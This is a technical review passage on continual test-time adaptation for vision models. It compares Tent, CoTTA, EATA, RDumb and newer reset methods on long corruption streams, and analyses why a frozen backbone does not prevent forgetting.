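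*Blocking the Leakage* (2026) reports much the same pattern but does the opposite. Its updates use g − UUᵀg, which removes the part inside the subspace. It argues that the model's core knowledge depends on those directions, and that confident mistakes have a small but persistent component within them. Scattered components largely cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while a persistent component grows in proportion to the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, random steps of length 1 add up to a distance of about 100, while a steady component of 0.05 adds up to 500. In a test with only images that the model initially misclassified, the method's accuracy on ImageNet-C still rose slightly, from 38.9% in the first round to 39.7% in the fortieth.

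Both papers report better results than earlier methods on long streams, though each projection removes the part of the update that the other keeps. Both projections also shorten every step, so some of the benefit may come from the model changing more slowly. Both papers identify the harmful images as those the model misclassifies with high confidence, which no confidence filter can remove. Randomly flipped labels have a similar effect in the Gaussian model because they also assign typical members of one class to another.

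### CoTTA's three safeguards

CoTTA tries to improve the labels and limit the drift at the same time. It uses a consistency update: a student copy of the network learns to match the predictions of a teacher copy, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Both copies start at θ₀. If the teacher's probabilities are q and the student's are p, the student minimises

L = −Σ_c q_c log p_c

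and a descent step pushes its score for class k in proportion to q_k − p_k. Suppose the student gives the foggy truck 0.6 for car, 0.3 for truck and 0.1 for bus, while the teacher gives it 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The push is then −0.1 on car and +0.1 on truck, so unlike entropy minimisation, a consistency update can lower the student's leading class. It relies on the two copies disagreeing, though. As *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) points out, the gradient is zero when student and teacher are equally confident in the same answer. If both make the same mistake, nothing corrects it, and a teacher more confident in the mistake deepens it.

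For each batch, the method of Wang and colleagues, who are not the Tent group, works as follows:

1. The unadapted source model gives its confidence. If it is high, the teacher's ordinary prediction becomes the label. If it is low, the label is the average of the teacher's predictions on 32 randomly altered copies, with changes such as colour shifts, blur, flips and added noise.
2. The student takes one gradient step towards these labels, updating all its weights.
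3. The teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's: θ′ ← aθ′ + (1 − a)θ, where a is just below 1.
4. Each student weight returns to its value in θ₀ with probability 0.01, independently of the others.

CoTTA outputs the teacher's prediction. Its three safeguards are teacher averaging, augmentation averaging and random restoration. Augmentation averaging, which averages predictions over altered copies of an image, should cancel some of the errors specific to one copy. CoTTA uses it only when confidence is low, which it takes as a sign of a large shift, because augmentation averaging sometimes made predictions worse on images close to the source domain.

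CoTTA needs much more memory and computation than Tent, because it stores the source model, the student and the teacher, and runs 32 extra passes through the teacher on each difficult batch. But Wang and colleagues say it can train every weight without collapsing, which gives it more capacity to adapt than methods that train only the normalisation layers.

### The teacher drifts as well

A slowly moving teacher is still a moving teacher. Without restoration, writing out its update over T steps gives

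θ′_T = a^T θ₀ + (1 − a) Σ_{s=1}^{T} a^(T−s) θ_s

where θ_s is the student after step s. The first term is the teacher's direct weight on the source model. Hoang and colleagues start their own teacher with an update rate of 0.001, which corresponds to an averaging factor of 0.999. With that value, the direct weight halves about every 693 steps. It is 47% after 750 steps, one pass through CIFAR-10-C at the usual batch size, and under 0.1% after 7,500 steps, or ten passes.

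The teacher can still resemble θ₀ by then, because the students it averages also started there, and how far it has moved depends on them. If the student drifts in one direction at a steady speed, the teacher will have covered 30% of the student's distance after 750 steps and 87% after 7,500. Averaging makes the teacher lag about 1,000 steps behind the student, which is long enough for the teacher to look stable on a short test.

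Restoration changes this by acting on the student. A weight with a 1% chance of restoration at each step returns to its source value every 100 steps on average, though about 37% of weights are not restored in any given 100 steps. If the updates push a weight by the same amount in the same direction at every step, its distance from θ₀ grows without limit unless it is restored, whereas restoration makes its average distance level off at 99 steps' worth of movement. The teacher averages the student's weights, so its average distance settles at the same level.

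Limiting how far the weights move does not limit how much accuracy the model loses. Ninety-nine steps at a high learning rate can greatly reduce accuracy, and CoTTA fails on some harder streams.

### What each part adds on CIFAR-10-C

Wang and colleagues added CoTTA's parts one at a time on the standard CIFAR-10-C stream. The last column of the table below gives the average errors they report. The two columns before it average their results over the first three corruptions (all noise) and over the last five.

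| Method (error, %) | First three | Last five | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed batch statistics only | 30.2 | 18.4 | 20.4 |
| Tent, reset at each new corruption | 27.1 | 16.7 | 18.6 |
| Tent, never reset | 24.7 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| CoTTA with teacher averaging only | 26.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 |
| With augmentation averaging added | 23.8 | 15.2 | 17.4 |
| With random restoration added | 24.1 | 13.4 | 16.2 |

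Comparing Tent with and without resets shows the effect of carrying updates forward. When Tent was reset to θ₀ before each corruption, it beat refreshed statistics on all 15, so its loss is useful for short periods. Without resets, it did even better on the second and third corruptions, probably because learning from one kind of noise helps with the next. After that it did worse than with resets, and its error on the contrast corruption was 20.3%, compared with 12.1% with resets. Resetting at the right moment requires knowing when the condition changes, and that information isn't available in continual test-time adaptation.

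The largest drop, from 20.7% to 18.3%, comes with teacher averaging. However, Tent trains only the affine parameters by entropy minimisation, while CoTTA trains every weight to match the teacher, so the improvement could come from the averaging, the larger set of trained parameters or the different loss.

Augmentation averaging reduced the error to 17.4%. Nearly all the gain came from frosted glass and the three kinds of noise, where the source model also did worse than on most other corruptions. From motion blur onwards, averaging made little difference except on the last two corruptions.

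Restoration reduced the error from 17.4% to 16.2%, and it helped mainly later in the sequence, as a safeguard against drift would. It made no overall improvement on the first three corruptions but reduced the error on each of the last ten by 1.3 to 3.0 points. Without restoration, CoTTA's averaged teacher had drifted far enough by the twelfth corruption, contrast, to do worse than a model that refreshed only its statistics and kept its learned weights fixed (13.6% error compared with 12.6%).

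The full method's result varied by only 0.1 points across five random seeds. *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* later obtained almost the same figures, 16.3% for CoTTA and 20.1% for Tent.

CoTTA restores weights regardless of what they do. Later methods select weights by Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. PETAL restores the least sensitive weights, according to Maharana and colleagues, while EATA penalises changes to the most sensitive. *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* aims to protect the most sensitive weights in the teacher, but its printed rule leaves the least sensitive unchanged. The paper reports 14.8% error for its own method, 15.9% for PETAL and 17.8% for EATA, which trains far fewer parameters. All three beat Tent, so there is no agreement yet on which weights an adapting model should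 leave unchanged.

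## What long streams show

Running Tent without resets did little harm on CIFAR-10-C, where its average error was almost the same as when only the batch statistics were updated. It did far more damage on CIFAR-100-C. Wang and colleagues, who introduced CoTTA, recorded 37.2% error on the first corruption and 90.4% on the last. Random guessing would give 99%.

| Error on CIFAR-100-C (%) | Gaussian noise (1st) | Defocus blur (4th) | Snow (8th) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (15th) | All fifteen |
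|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 73.0 | 29.3 | 39.5 | 55.1 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| Refreshed statistics only | 42.1 | 27.6 | 34.9 | 30.3 | 41.2 | 35.4 |
| Tent, never reset | 37.2 | 37.9 | 58.4 | 82.3 | 90.4 | 60.9 |
| CoTTA | 40.1 | 26.9 | 32.8 | 26.9 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

Tent did better than refreshed statistics on the first three corruptions and worse on the other twelve. From the sixth onwards it was also worse than the unadapted source model. CoTTA's lead over refreshed statistics grew from 2.0 points on the first corruption to 7.7 on the last.

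In *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, Tent's error on JPEG images, the last corruption in the stream, was 96.9% without resets and 37.3% when it was reset at each new corruption. Averaged over the whole stream, its error was 68.4% without resets and 31.3% with them. Both versions minimised the same loss on the same images, so the gap comes from updates made during earlier corruptions.

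Other networks decline much less. *EcoTTA* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) ran Tent through the same 15 corruptions on a WideResNet-40 trained partly on augmented images to make it more robust. Tent averaged 38.3% error, compared with 41.1% for refreshed statistics. On a ResNet-50, Tent was slightly worse than refreshed statistics, at 45.9% against 44.5%.

### Ten rounds of the same weather

In the driving test, a model makes 16,000 updates over the ten rounds of ACDC, one each time it sees an image. The same images return in every round, so a falling score cannot come from harder data. The scores in the table are averages over the four conditions.

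| mIoU on ACDC (%) | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Refreshed statistics only | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Tent, never reset | 56.7 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 47.8 |
| CoTTA | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |

Tent started level with the unadapted SegFormer and finished 8.9 points below it. Its score on night driving, already the weakest condition, fell the most, from 40.2% to 29.8%. Tent averaged 52.3% over all ten rounds, slightly better than refreshed statistics, but by the last round it was four points worse. CoTTA stayed about two points above the unadapted SegFormer throughout and barely improved after the first round.

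Tent only did harm on ACDC, perhaps unsurprisingly, since it had little to gain there. Song and colleagues built a test where adaptation was badly needed. They added artificial brightness, fog, frost and snow to Cityscapes images and repeated the four conditions ten times. Without adaptation, their ResNet-50-based network averaged 37.2% mIoU. Tent raised that to 54.6% in the first round, but mIoU had dropped to 29.9% by the tenth.

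### Length, change and step size

Results on ImageNet-C show how much the length of the stream matters. With 5,000 images per corruption, Wang and colleagues measured 66.5% error for Tent, down from the source model's 82.4%. Press and colleagues used all 50,000 images per corruption, and Tent's error was 84.4%, worse than the 82.0% without adaptation. Both groups used a ResNet-50 and averaged over ten orders of the corruptions. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2023) reports a similar pattern for a wider set of methods. All of them reduced the error with 5,000 images per corruption, but with 50,000 very few avoided collapse or a gradual decline in performance.

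A long stream need not be a changing one, and Marsden and colleagues tried to separate the two. They tracked how far Tent's predictions strayed from the true mix of classes, using the total variation distance:

d = ½ Σ_c |π_c − π̂_c|

Here π_c is the true share of class c and π̂_c is the share of images that the model assigns to it. The distance is zero when the shares match, and close to 1 when there are many classes and the model assigns every image to the same one. On CIFAR-100-C, when the researchers repeated a single corruption, Tent's distance rose a little and then held steady in most cases. When the corruptions followed one another in random order, the distance kept rising at every learning rate they tried. It rose fastest when neighbouring images came from different corruptions. On ImageNet-C, repeating a single corruption was enough to make Tent collapse to a few classes for about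 half of the 15 corruptions.

In the same paper, Marsden and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to 40,000 images with one corruption, then tested it on held-out images with every corruption and on clean ones. With both entropy minimisation and fine-tuning on the true labels, a learning rate ten times higher lowered the error on the same and similar corruptions but raised it on others and on clean images. Better pseudo-labels could therefore prevent only part of the damage, because training on a narrow set of images makes a network forget even when every label is right.

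Lowering the learning rate slows the decline in accuracy. Song and colleagues ran Tent at a learning rate of 0.00001 on CIFAR-100-C's 15 corruptions, repeated for 100 rounds, or 15 million images. The error fell from 39.7% at first to 36.5% after 8 rounds, then rose slowly to 38.6% by the hundredth, still lower than at the start. An operator watching the first 8 rounds, which covered more than a million images, would have had no warning of the rise.

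Press and colleagues, however, ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity for 100 million images without collapse, which is partly why they wanted an ImageNet-scale test. Tent can still raise error on CIFAR-10-C. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, each corruption grew from severity 1 to 5 and faded again before the next began. The images were easier on average, with 24.8% error for the source model, but Tent's error was 30.7%. Refreshed statistics gave 13.7% and CoTTA 10.4%.

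### Continuously Changing Corruptions

Concatenating the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions gives a stream of 750,000 images, which Press and colleagues considered too short to tell a stable method from one that is failing slowly. The corruptions also differ in difficulty and change abruptly. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), has 7.5 million images per run, equivalent to almost 70 hours of video at 30 frames a second. With 64 images per batch, a model makes about 117,000 updates.

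Each image carries two corruptions. Over the stream, the severity of the first falls in steps of 0.25 while that of the second rises, and then a third corruption begins to replace the second. To hold the difficulty steady, Press and colleagues first measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs for every pair of corruptions at every combination of severities, using 463 million corrupted images in total. They then created easy, medium and hard splits by choosing sequences of severities that kept the ResNet-50's accuracy near 34%, 17% and 2%, respectively. Each split has nine runs, one for each combination of three corruption orders and three speeds of change.

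The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000, so each appears about 150 times in a run, with a different crop and usually a different corruption. This repetition could in principle help a model, which would make the collapses on this benchmark more striking.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, with the concatenated ImageNet-C stream for comparison. ETA is EATA without the penalty on changes to important weights.

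| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C in sequence | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Refreshed statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

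A user who tested only on the shorter stream would have preferred ETA to EATA and thought CoTTA nearly twice as accurate as the source model. On CCC, CoTTA was less accurate than the source model on all three splits. The test may be somewhat unfair to CoTTA, because Press and colleagues restored 0.1% of its weights at each step, while Wang and colleagues report using 1%. By the earlier reasoning, a steadily pushed weight can move 99 steps' worth at the 1% rate and 999 at the 0.1% rate.

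Refreshed statistics beat the source model on every split. Most of the methods that also trained weights ended up doing worse than this.

EATA was the strongest method without resets on the ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, it collapsed on the medium split, reaching 38.5% accuracy against 42.0% without adaptation. On the shorter ImageNet-C stream, the same combination had improved accuracy from 40.1% to 44.4%. Press and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by strengthening EATA's penalty, but accuracy dropped to 27.8% when they raised the penalty's weight by half and to 16.5% when they doubled it. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply drifted too far because the penalty was too weak. On the hard split, EATA also did worse than no adaptation on two other transformers.

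Press and colleagues use a small model to show how early gains can precede collapse. A normalisation layer and a linear classifier separate two classes of points in a plane, and Tent adjusts only the scales. When they rotated the data slightly and added moderate noise, entropy minimisation found a direction that separated the classes and stayed there. With more noise at nearly a right angle to that direction, the classifier reached the accurate solution but then moved on to one where the noise produced confident predictions that were often wrong, and entropy fell throughout.

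### Clean images between corruptions

CCC measures accuracy on the stream but not on the source domain. Marsden and colleagues tested source accuracy by showing the model 50,000 images with Gaussian noise, then the 50,000 clean validation images, then shot noise, then the clean images again, and so on, while it kept adapting. CoTTA's error on the clean images rose after each corruption.

CoTTA had hundreds of batches of clean images to recover on each time, so self-training on source data apparently did not undo the damage. The result also differs from Kim and colleagues' measurements on clean CIFAR-100 images, where CoTTA's error was almost the same after the last corruption as after the first. That stream had a fifth as many images per corruption and 100 classes instead of 1,000, so both results can be right. ROID, which averages its weights with those of the source model after each update,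 kept its source accuracy in the alternating test.

### Natural shifts

Paintings, sketches and clip art differ from photographs in ways that corruption filters do not reproduce. Marsden and colleagues tested several methods on ImageNet-D109, which covers 109 ImageNet classes in five styles.

| Error on ImageNet-D109 (%) | Source model | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.8 | 52.9 | 50.8 |
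| Swin transformer | 51.4 | 66.1 | 49.9 |
| Vision transformer | 53.6 | 84.0 | 73.4 |

Tent and CoTTA both improved the ResNet-50 but seriously harmed the vision transformer. The stream is short, so its length explains little of this. On a set of 50,000 sketches, where the style never changes, CoTTA raised the vision transformer's error from the source model's 70.6% to 95.5%. A poorly chosen learning rate could be responsible, but a deployed system has no labels for choosing a better one.

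Accuracy can also decline slowly when natural shifts repeat. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, cycled a ResNet-50 through four of the ImageNet-D109 styles 20 times. The source model's accuracy was 32.5%. SAR, which filters out high-entropy images, fell from 40.9% on the first visit to 33.1% on the last, and ETA fell from 41.2% to 34.2%. Both lost most of what they had gained from adaptation, though neither collapsed to below the source model's accuracy. CoTTA fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%, and ROID stayed at about 46%.

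How much a model deteriorates also depends on its original training data. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* used Office-Home, a dataset with 65 classes in four styles. It trained a network on one style, then cycled it through the other three styles ten times. Tent's error on a network trained on artworks was 79.2% without resets and 48.1% with a reset at each change of style. Its error on a network trained on real-world images was 47.7% without resets and 41.8% with them. Going without resets raised Tent's error by 19.5 points on average, compared with 1.5 points for DUA, a method that updates the running normalisation statistics and leaves the learned weights alone.

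### Resetting on a schedule

Resetting the adapted parameters to θ₀ at fixed intervals limits how much damage can accumulate. RDumb, the version by Press and colleagues, runs ETA and resets it every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. They also tested ETA without resets, and on CCC's medium split, adding resets raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%.

The reset interval came from a search on four ImageNet-C corruptions that the benchmark leaves out. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000, so resetting very often lowered accuracy more than resetting somewhat late. Resetting works well with ETA because ETA adapts fast. Starting from θ₀, ETA reached its best accuracy on a corruption after about 200 steps, and its accuracy then fell more slowly than it had risen.

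RDumb resets the model to θ₀ every 1,000 steps, but adaptation can still lower accuracy between resets. On the hard split with a Swin transformer, RDumb's accuracy was 8.0%, compared with 9.3% for the unadapted model.

A reset also throws away useful learning. Lim and colleagues compared RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset on the hard split. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, while the helpful ones raised it by 4.3. On average, then, a reset lowered accuracy by about two points at first, even though resetting raised ETA's accuracy over the whole run from 0.3% to 9.8%. After a harmful reset, the model took 214 batches on average to regain its earlier accuracy. Lim and colleagues put the total recovery time at 20% of all steps, but if only 40% of resets are harmful, it is closer to 9%.

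The loss from resetting is easiest to see when conditions recur. Lim and colleagues repeated four difficult ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times. ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first visit to 38.0% on the last. With RDumb's resets added, its accuracy was 35.6% on the first visit and 35.8% on the last. It was higher in between, averaging 37.2% over all 20 visits, compared with 38.0% without resets.

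### Deciding when to reset, and how much

An alternative is to reset the model when conditions change. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* detects changes with a second copy of the source model that is never updated. The method keeps a running average of that copy's batch statistics and resets the adapting model when a new batch's statistics differ sharply from the average. On CIFAR-100-C, this gave 31.6% error, close to the 31.3% from resetting when every change was known.

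Those changes were abrupt. Sharp departures should be rarer on a stream like CCC, where one corruption fades into the next. A camera left in the same fog for a week would never trigger a reset, even though Tent can collapse on a single unchanging corruption.

Two methods from 2026 instead monitor the adapting model for signs of failure. The size of its weights is a poor warning sign. In a run of ETA on CCC, Press and colleagues found that the weights grew noticeably only after accuracy had collapsed.

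Lim and colleagues monitor how far the predictions concentrate on a few classes. Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), averages the raw scores over a batch, applies the softmax to get probabilities p̂, and computes

C_t = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c

This is the negative of the entropy, so it rises towards zero as the predictions concentrate. ASR resets the model when C_t exceeds its own running average C̄_{t−1}. It resets only a share of the layers, counting back from the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin:

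r_t = r₀ + λ(C_t − C̄_{t−1})

A larger jump in concentration resets more layers. ASR also stores averages of past adapted weights, and a penalty pulls the most important parameters back towards them after a reset.

| Accuracy on CCC (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA with RDumb's resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
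| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

About 38% of ASR's resets still lowered accuracy, but by only 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches. On the four recurring corruptions, the accuracy of ROID with ASR rose from 35.7% on the first visit to 43.0% on the twentieth, so partial resets let it keep learning. Choosing when to reset and which layers to reset both helped. In a test on one order of the corruptions, ROID with ASR averaged 38.3% over the three splits, compared with 35.9% when resets came at a fixed interval and 35.4% when every reset covered all the layers.

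A batch that really contains mostly cars will also look concentrated. Lim and colleagues accept such false alarms, arguing that a lopsided batch produces a harmful update anyway. Accuracy improved when they lowered the threshold and made false alarms more common. ASR takes 0.2 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID alone. Its designers chose its settings on a small part of CCC's hard split, where it shows its largest gains.

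The second method tracks how often the model changes its mind. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, compare the current model's predictions with those of the model one step earlier and add up the changes of class, weighted by confidence. When this quantity, LF, starts rising quickly from its lowest value so far, their method (ABR) blends the weights with the source model's:

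θ_t = λ_t θ₀ + (1 − λ_t) θ_{t−1}, with λ_t = LF_t / (LF_t + LF_min)

LF_t is never smaller than LF_min, so λ_t is at least one half and every reset moves the weights at least halfway back to θ₀. If LF_t is three times LF_min, the reset moves them three quarters of the way.

ABR scored 51.4%, 43.7% and 12.7% on the easy, medium and hard splits, compared with 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6% for RDumb. However, ABR builds on EATA, which includes a penalty that RDumb's base method, ETA, lacks. When Lim and colleagues added fixed resets to EATA, it scored 50.0%, 39.9% and 11.1%. Compared with that version instead of RDumb, ABR's advantage would shrink by about a third on the easy split and half on the hard one.

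### Batch size, order and reruns

Small batches can produce what looks like collapse even without drift. Song and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-100-C and found that its error rose from 40.9% with 16 images per batch to 58.6% with 4 and 99.0% with 1. Refreshing the normalization statistics alone gave nearly the same errors (41.1%, 59.9% and 99.1%), so poor estimates of those statistics caused the failure. Blending the stored statistics with the new ones reduced Tent's error at a batch size of 1 to 52.2%.

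Halving the batch size also doubles the number of update steps over the same images, so RDumb, which resets the model every 1,000 steps, resets it after half as many images. Lim and colleagues found that RDumb worked best at 64 images per batch, the size Press and colleagues had tuned it for.

Accuracy depends enough on the order of the corruptions that results from a single order can mislead. In Press and colleagues' experiments, Tent's accuracy over ten orders of the ImageNet-C stream averaged 15.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so Tent probably beat the source model's 18.0% on some orders. The CIFAR-100-C figures of 37.2% and 90.4% come from one fixed order.

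Learning rates and optimisers also differ between papers. On ImageNet-C, *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* reports 69.5% error for Tent without resets, slightly worse than the 68.6% for refreshed statistics. Marsden and colleagues found Tent six points better than refreshed statistics. The first paper used a different optimiser from Tent's designers and four times their ImageNet learning rate.

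Different groups can get different results from the same method on the same benchmark. On CCC's hard split with a ResNet-50, Press and colleagues measured 8.7% accuracy for EATA, well above the source model, while Lim and colleagues measured 0.8%, below it. For ETA on the medium split, the two groups report 1.1% and 19.0% respectively. Implementation differences may account for some of this. EATA's official code uses clean ImageNet images to estimate which weights to protect. Press and colleagues held that the setting forbids this, so they used the first 2,000 images of the stream instead.

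## What a frozen backbone guarantees and what it does not

Resets and penalties let the pretrained weights move and then pull them back. Freezing the backbone keeps them where they are. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Forgetting happens when updates overwrite pretrained weights.
2. Updates cannot overwrite frozen weights.
3. A deployed system with a frozen backbone therefore keeps the ability it had on source data.

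Zhang, Borse and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *AuxAdapt* for a video-segmentation system that attaches a small trainable network to a larger frozen one. Because the larger network stays unchanged, they write, "we fundamentally prevent catastrophic forgetting". The survey by Maharana and colleagues similarly describes forgetting as a long-term loss of source knowledge caused by continual updates to the model's parameters.

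Freezing the backbone guarantees that the pretrained weights stay the same. The argument that this prevents forgetting assumes that overwriting those weights is the only way to lose accuracy. This assumption is the weak point, because researchers measure forgetting as lost accuracy, which depends on the whole deployed system, including any parts added for adaptation.

### Every update is also an addition

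Let θ₀ stand for the frozen weights and φ_t for the trainable parts after t updates. For an input x, the system computes

f(x; θ₀, φ_t)

and φ₀ is the state of the trainable parts at deployment. Nothing here limits how strongly φ can affect the output.

Tent trains the backbone's own scale γ and shift β, so it does not have a frozen backbone. But suppose an engineer freezes both at their source values, γ₀ and β₀, and gives each normalisation layer two new parameters, u and v, which start at zero:

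y = (γ₀ + u)x̂ + (β₀ + v)

The gradients for u and v are the same as those for γ and β, respectively, so gradient descent takes the same steps and every prediction is unchanged. The system therefore collapses on long streams exactly as Tent does, even though its backbone is now frozen. Adding a trainable parameter for every weight in θ₀ would likewise turn ordinary training of the whole network into training on top of a frozen backbone.

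Freezing the backbone therefore rules out very little unless we specify what φ can do. Modules added in practice are much smaller than the backbone, but training few parameters doesn't prevent forgetting either. Tent, for example, trains under 1% of the network's parameters and can still forget.

### Recovery

Freezing the backbone guarantees that the operator can restore the model's original behaviour. Resetting the adapted parameters to φ₀, along with any normalisation statistics that have changed, gives f(x; θ₀, φ₀) again for every input, no matter how long the stream was or how bad the updates were. The operator needs to store only φ₀ and the original statistics, because θ₀ has not changed.

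In many designs, engineers first train the added parts on source data, so φ₀ already affects the output. Restoring φ₀ then recovers the system as deployed. To recover the original pretrained network, the operator has to bypass the added parts.

Any method can offer the same guarantee if the operator saves a copy of θ₀. Press and colleagues use such a copy to reset ETA, which trains the backbone's own parameters. Storing a copy also takes little memory compared with adapting. In experiments by Song and colleagues, an unadapted ResNet-50 took 91 MB of memory, while running Tent on it took 926 MB, mostly for intermediate results needed to calculate gradients.

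A frozen backbone also lets the system compute the source model's prediction for the current image at any time and compare it with the adapted prediction. AuxAdapt needs no extra computation to get the source prediction, because its frozen network already scores every frame. If the added parts sit inside the backbone, the system has to run the network again with those parts switched off.

Recovery requires somebody to notice that the system has gone wrong, which is difficult without labels. Restoring φ₀ also discards everything the system has learned since deployment. Finally, freezing the backbone does not protect what φ has learned about earlier conditions. If updates at night overwrite what φ learned in fog, that knowledge cannot be recovered from θ₀, which never contained it.

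### One trainable number is enough

A system can lose its source ability with every pretrained weight in place. A minimal example needs just one trainable parameter.

In this example, a frozen model chooses between two classes, A and B. It predicts A when its margin m, the score for A minus the score for B, is positive. The margin is +1 for 60% of inputs, all from class A, and −1 for the other 40%, all from class B, so the model is always right. We then add a trainable bias b, initially 0, to every margin and update b by entropy minimisation.

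If p is the probability of class A, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the gradient of the entropy is

∂H/∂m = −m p(1 − p)

A descent step therefore pushes b by an amount proportional to g(m) = m p(1 − p). The sign of g is the sign of the margin, so each input pushes b towards its own predicted class. With the bias included, the margins are 1 + b and b − 1, and the average push is

0.6 g(1 + b) − 0.4 g(1 − b)

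At b = 0, the average push is 0.2 × 0.197, or about 0.039, so b starts to rise. It keeps rising at least until it reaches 1, because while b is between 0 and 1, g(1 + b) is at least 0.197 and g(1 − b) is at most 0.197, which keeps the average push at 0.039 or more. Once b passes 1, the margin is also positive for inputs from class B, so every input pushes b upwards. The model now labels every input A, and its error rate is 40%.

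With a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about 130 steps. The loss does not reveal the problem, because average entropy falls from 0.58 at the start to 0.50 when b reaches 1 and 0.20 when it reaches 3. If the inputs are source data, clean error has risen by 40 percentage points, which is catastrophic forgetting by the usual measure, even though θ₀ has not changed. Setting b back to 0 restores perfect accuracy.

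An even split between the classes would only delay the problem. The pushes cancel exactly at b = 0, but any small disturbance moves b away from 0, and b then keeps moving in that direction.

With larger margins of +3 and −3 and the same 60:40 split, b settles at about 0.36 and every prediction stays correct, because already confident predictions push b less as their confidence grows. A frozen model that is sure of its answers can therefore resist this drift for a while, but test-time adaptation is meant for conditions in which the model has become less sure.

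The example also shows that guaranteeing stable predictions requires restricting φ. A prediction stays the same if the added part can change the gap between the top class and every other class only by less than the gap itself. Limiting b to values between −0.9 and 0.9 would protect every answer here, but it would also prevent the system from correcting any mistake that the frozen model makes with a margin of 0.9 or more.

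### Three systems with added modules

Song and colleagues tested whether real systems drift in this way. Using a ResNet-50, they tested three designs that add trainable modules to a pretrained network, and compared resetting them at each new corruption with never resetting them. The designs differ in what they freeze and where the added modules act.

TinyTL, the method of Cai, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny Transfer Learning*, freezes less than its description as a frozen-weight method suggests. Its designers wanted to train networks on phones and other small devices using labelled data. Computing the gradient of a layer's weights requires storing the layer's inputs, which takes a lot of memory, while the gradient of its biases does not. They therefore froze the weights W and trained the biases b, together with the final classifier and a small residual module r in each block:

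output = F_W(a) + b + F_r(reduced a)

Here a is the layer's input, and the module works on a smaller version of it to save memory. The biases belong to the pretrained network, so training them leaves the backbone only partly frozen. The convolutions in a ResNet-50 have no biases, so the trained biases are mostly the β shifts of the normalisation layers, which make up half of the parameters Tent trains.

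Yang, Rakin and Fan (2022) also designed *Rep-Net* for labelled data on small devices. It runs a small trainable network alongside the frozen backbone, and the two exchange features at regular intervals. The backbone's weights stay fixed, but its later layers receive altered inputs, so it computes different features.

AuxAdapt trains a small network alongside a larger one whose computation it leaves unchanged. Both networks score the possible labels for each pixel, and the system adds their scores and picks the label with the highest total. The smaller network then trains on that choice as a pseudo-label. Each update uses a single frame, so Zhang and colleagues also fix the batch-normalisation statistics. Their goal was to stop labels flickering between video frames, not to handle new weather.

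Song and colleagues replaced the supervised loss in TinyTL and Rep-Net with entropy minimisation and used a ResNet-18 as AuxAdapt's smaller network. They first trained all the added modules briefly on source data. The table gives average online error on CIFAR-100-C, where the unadapted ResNet-50 had 73.8% error.

| Method | What it trains | Error with resets (%) | Error without resets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
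| Refreshed statistics only | Nothing | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| Tent | γ and β in the backbone | 40.1 | 45.9 |
| TinyTL | Residual modules; also biases and classifier in the original design | 40.5 | 77.4 |
| Rep-Net | Side network that exchanges features | 41.5 | 52.1 |
| AuxAdapt | Second network, added at the output | 44.0 | 45.8 |

With resets, TinyTL did almost as well as Tent. Without them, its error nearly doubled and exceeded the unadapted model's, which Press and colleagues define as collapse. Rep-Net did not collapse in that sense, but it ended up 7.6 points worse than refreshing the statistics and training nothing. Going without resets hurt both methods more than it hurt Tent, even though Tent trains parameters inside the backbone. The damage was smaller on CIFAR-10-C, where TinyTL's error rose from 15.8% to 21.9% and Rep-Net's from 15.2% to 20.9%.

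In the column with resets, restoring the modules before each corruption kept all three systems useful. The column without resets shows that a system with guaranteed recovery can still perform poorly until it is restored. These are errors on corrupted images, so they measure accumulated damage to online accuracy but not how much clean accuracy each system lost.

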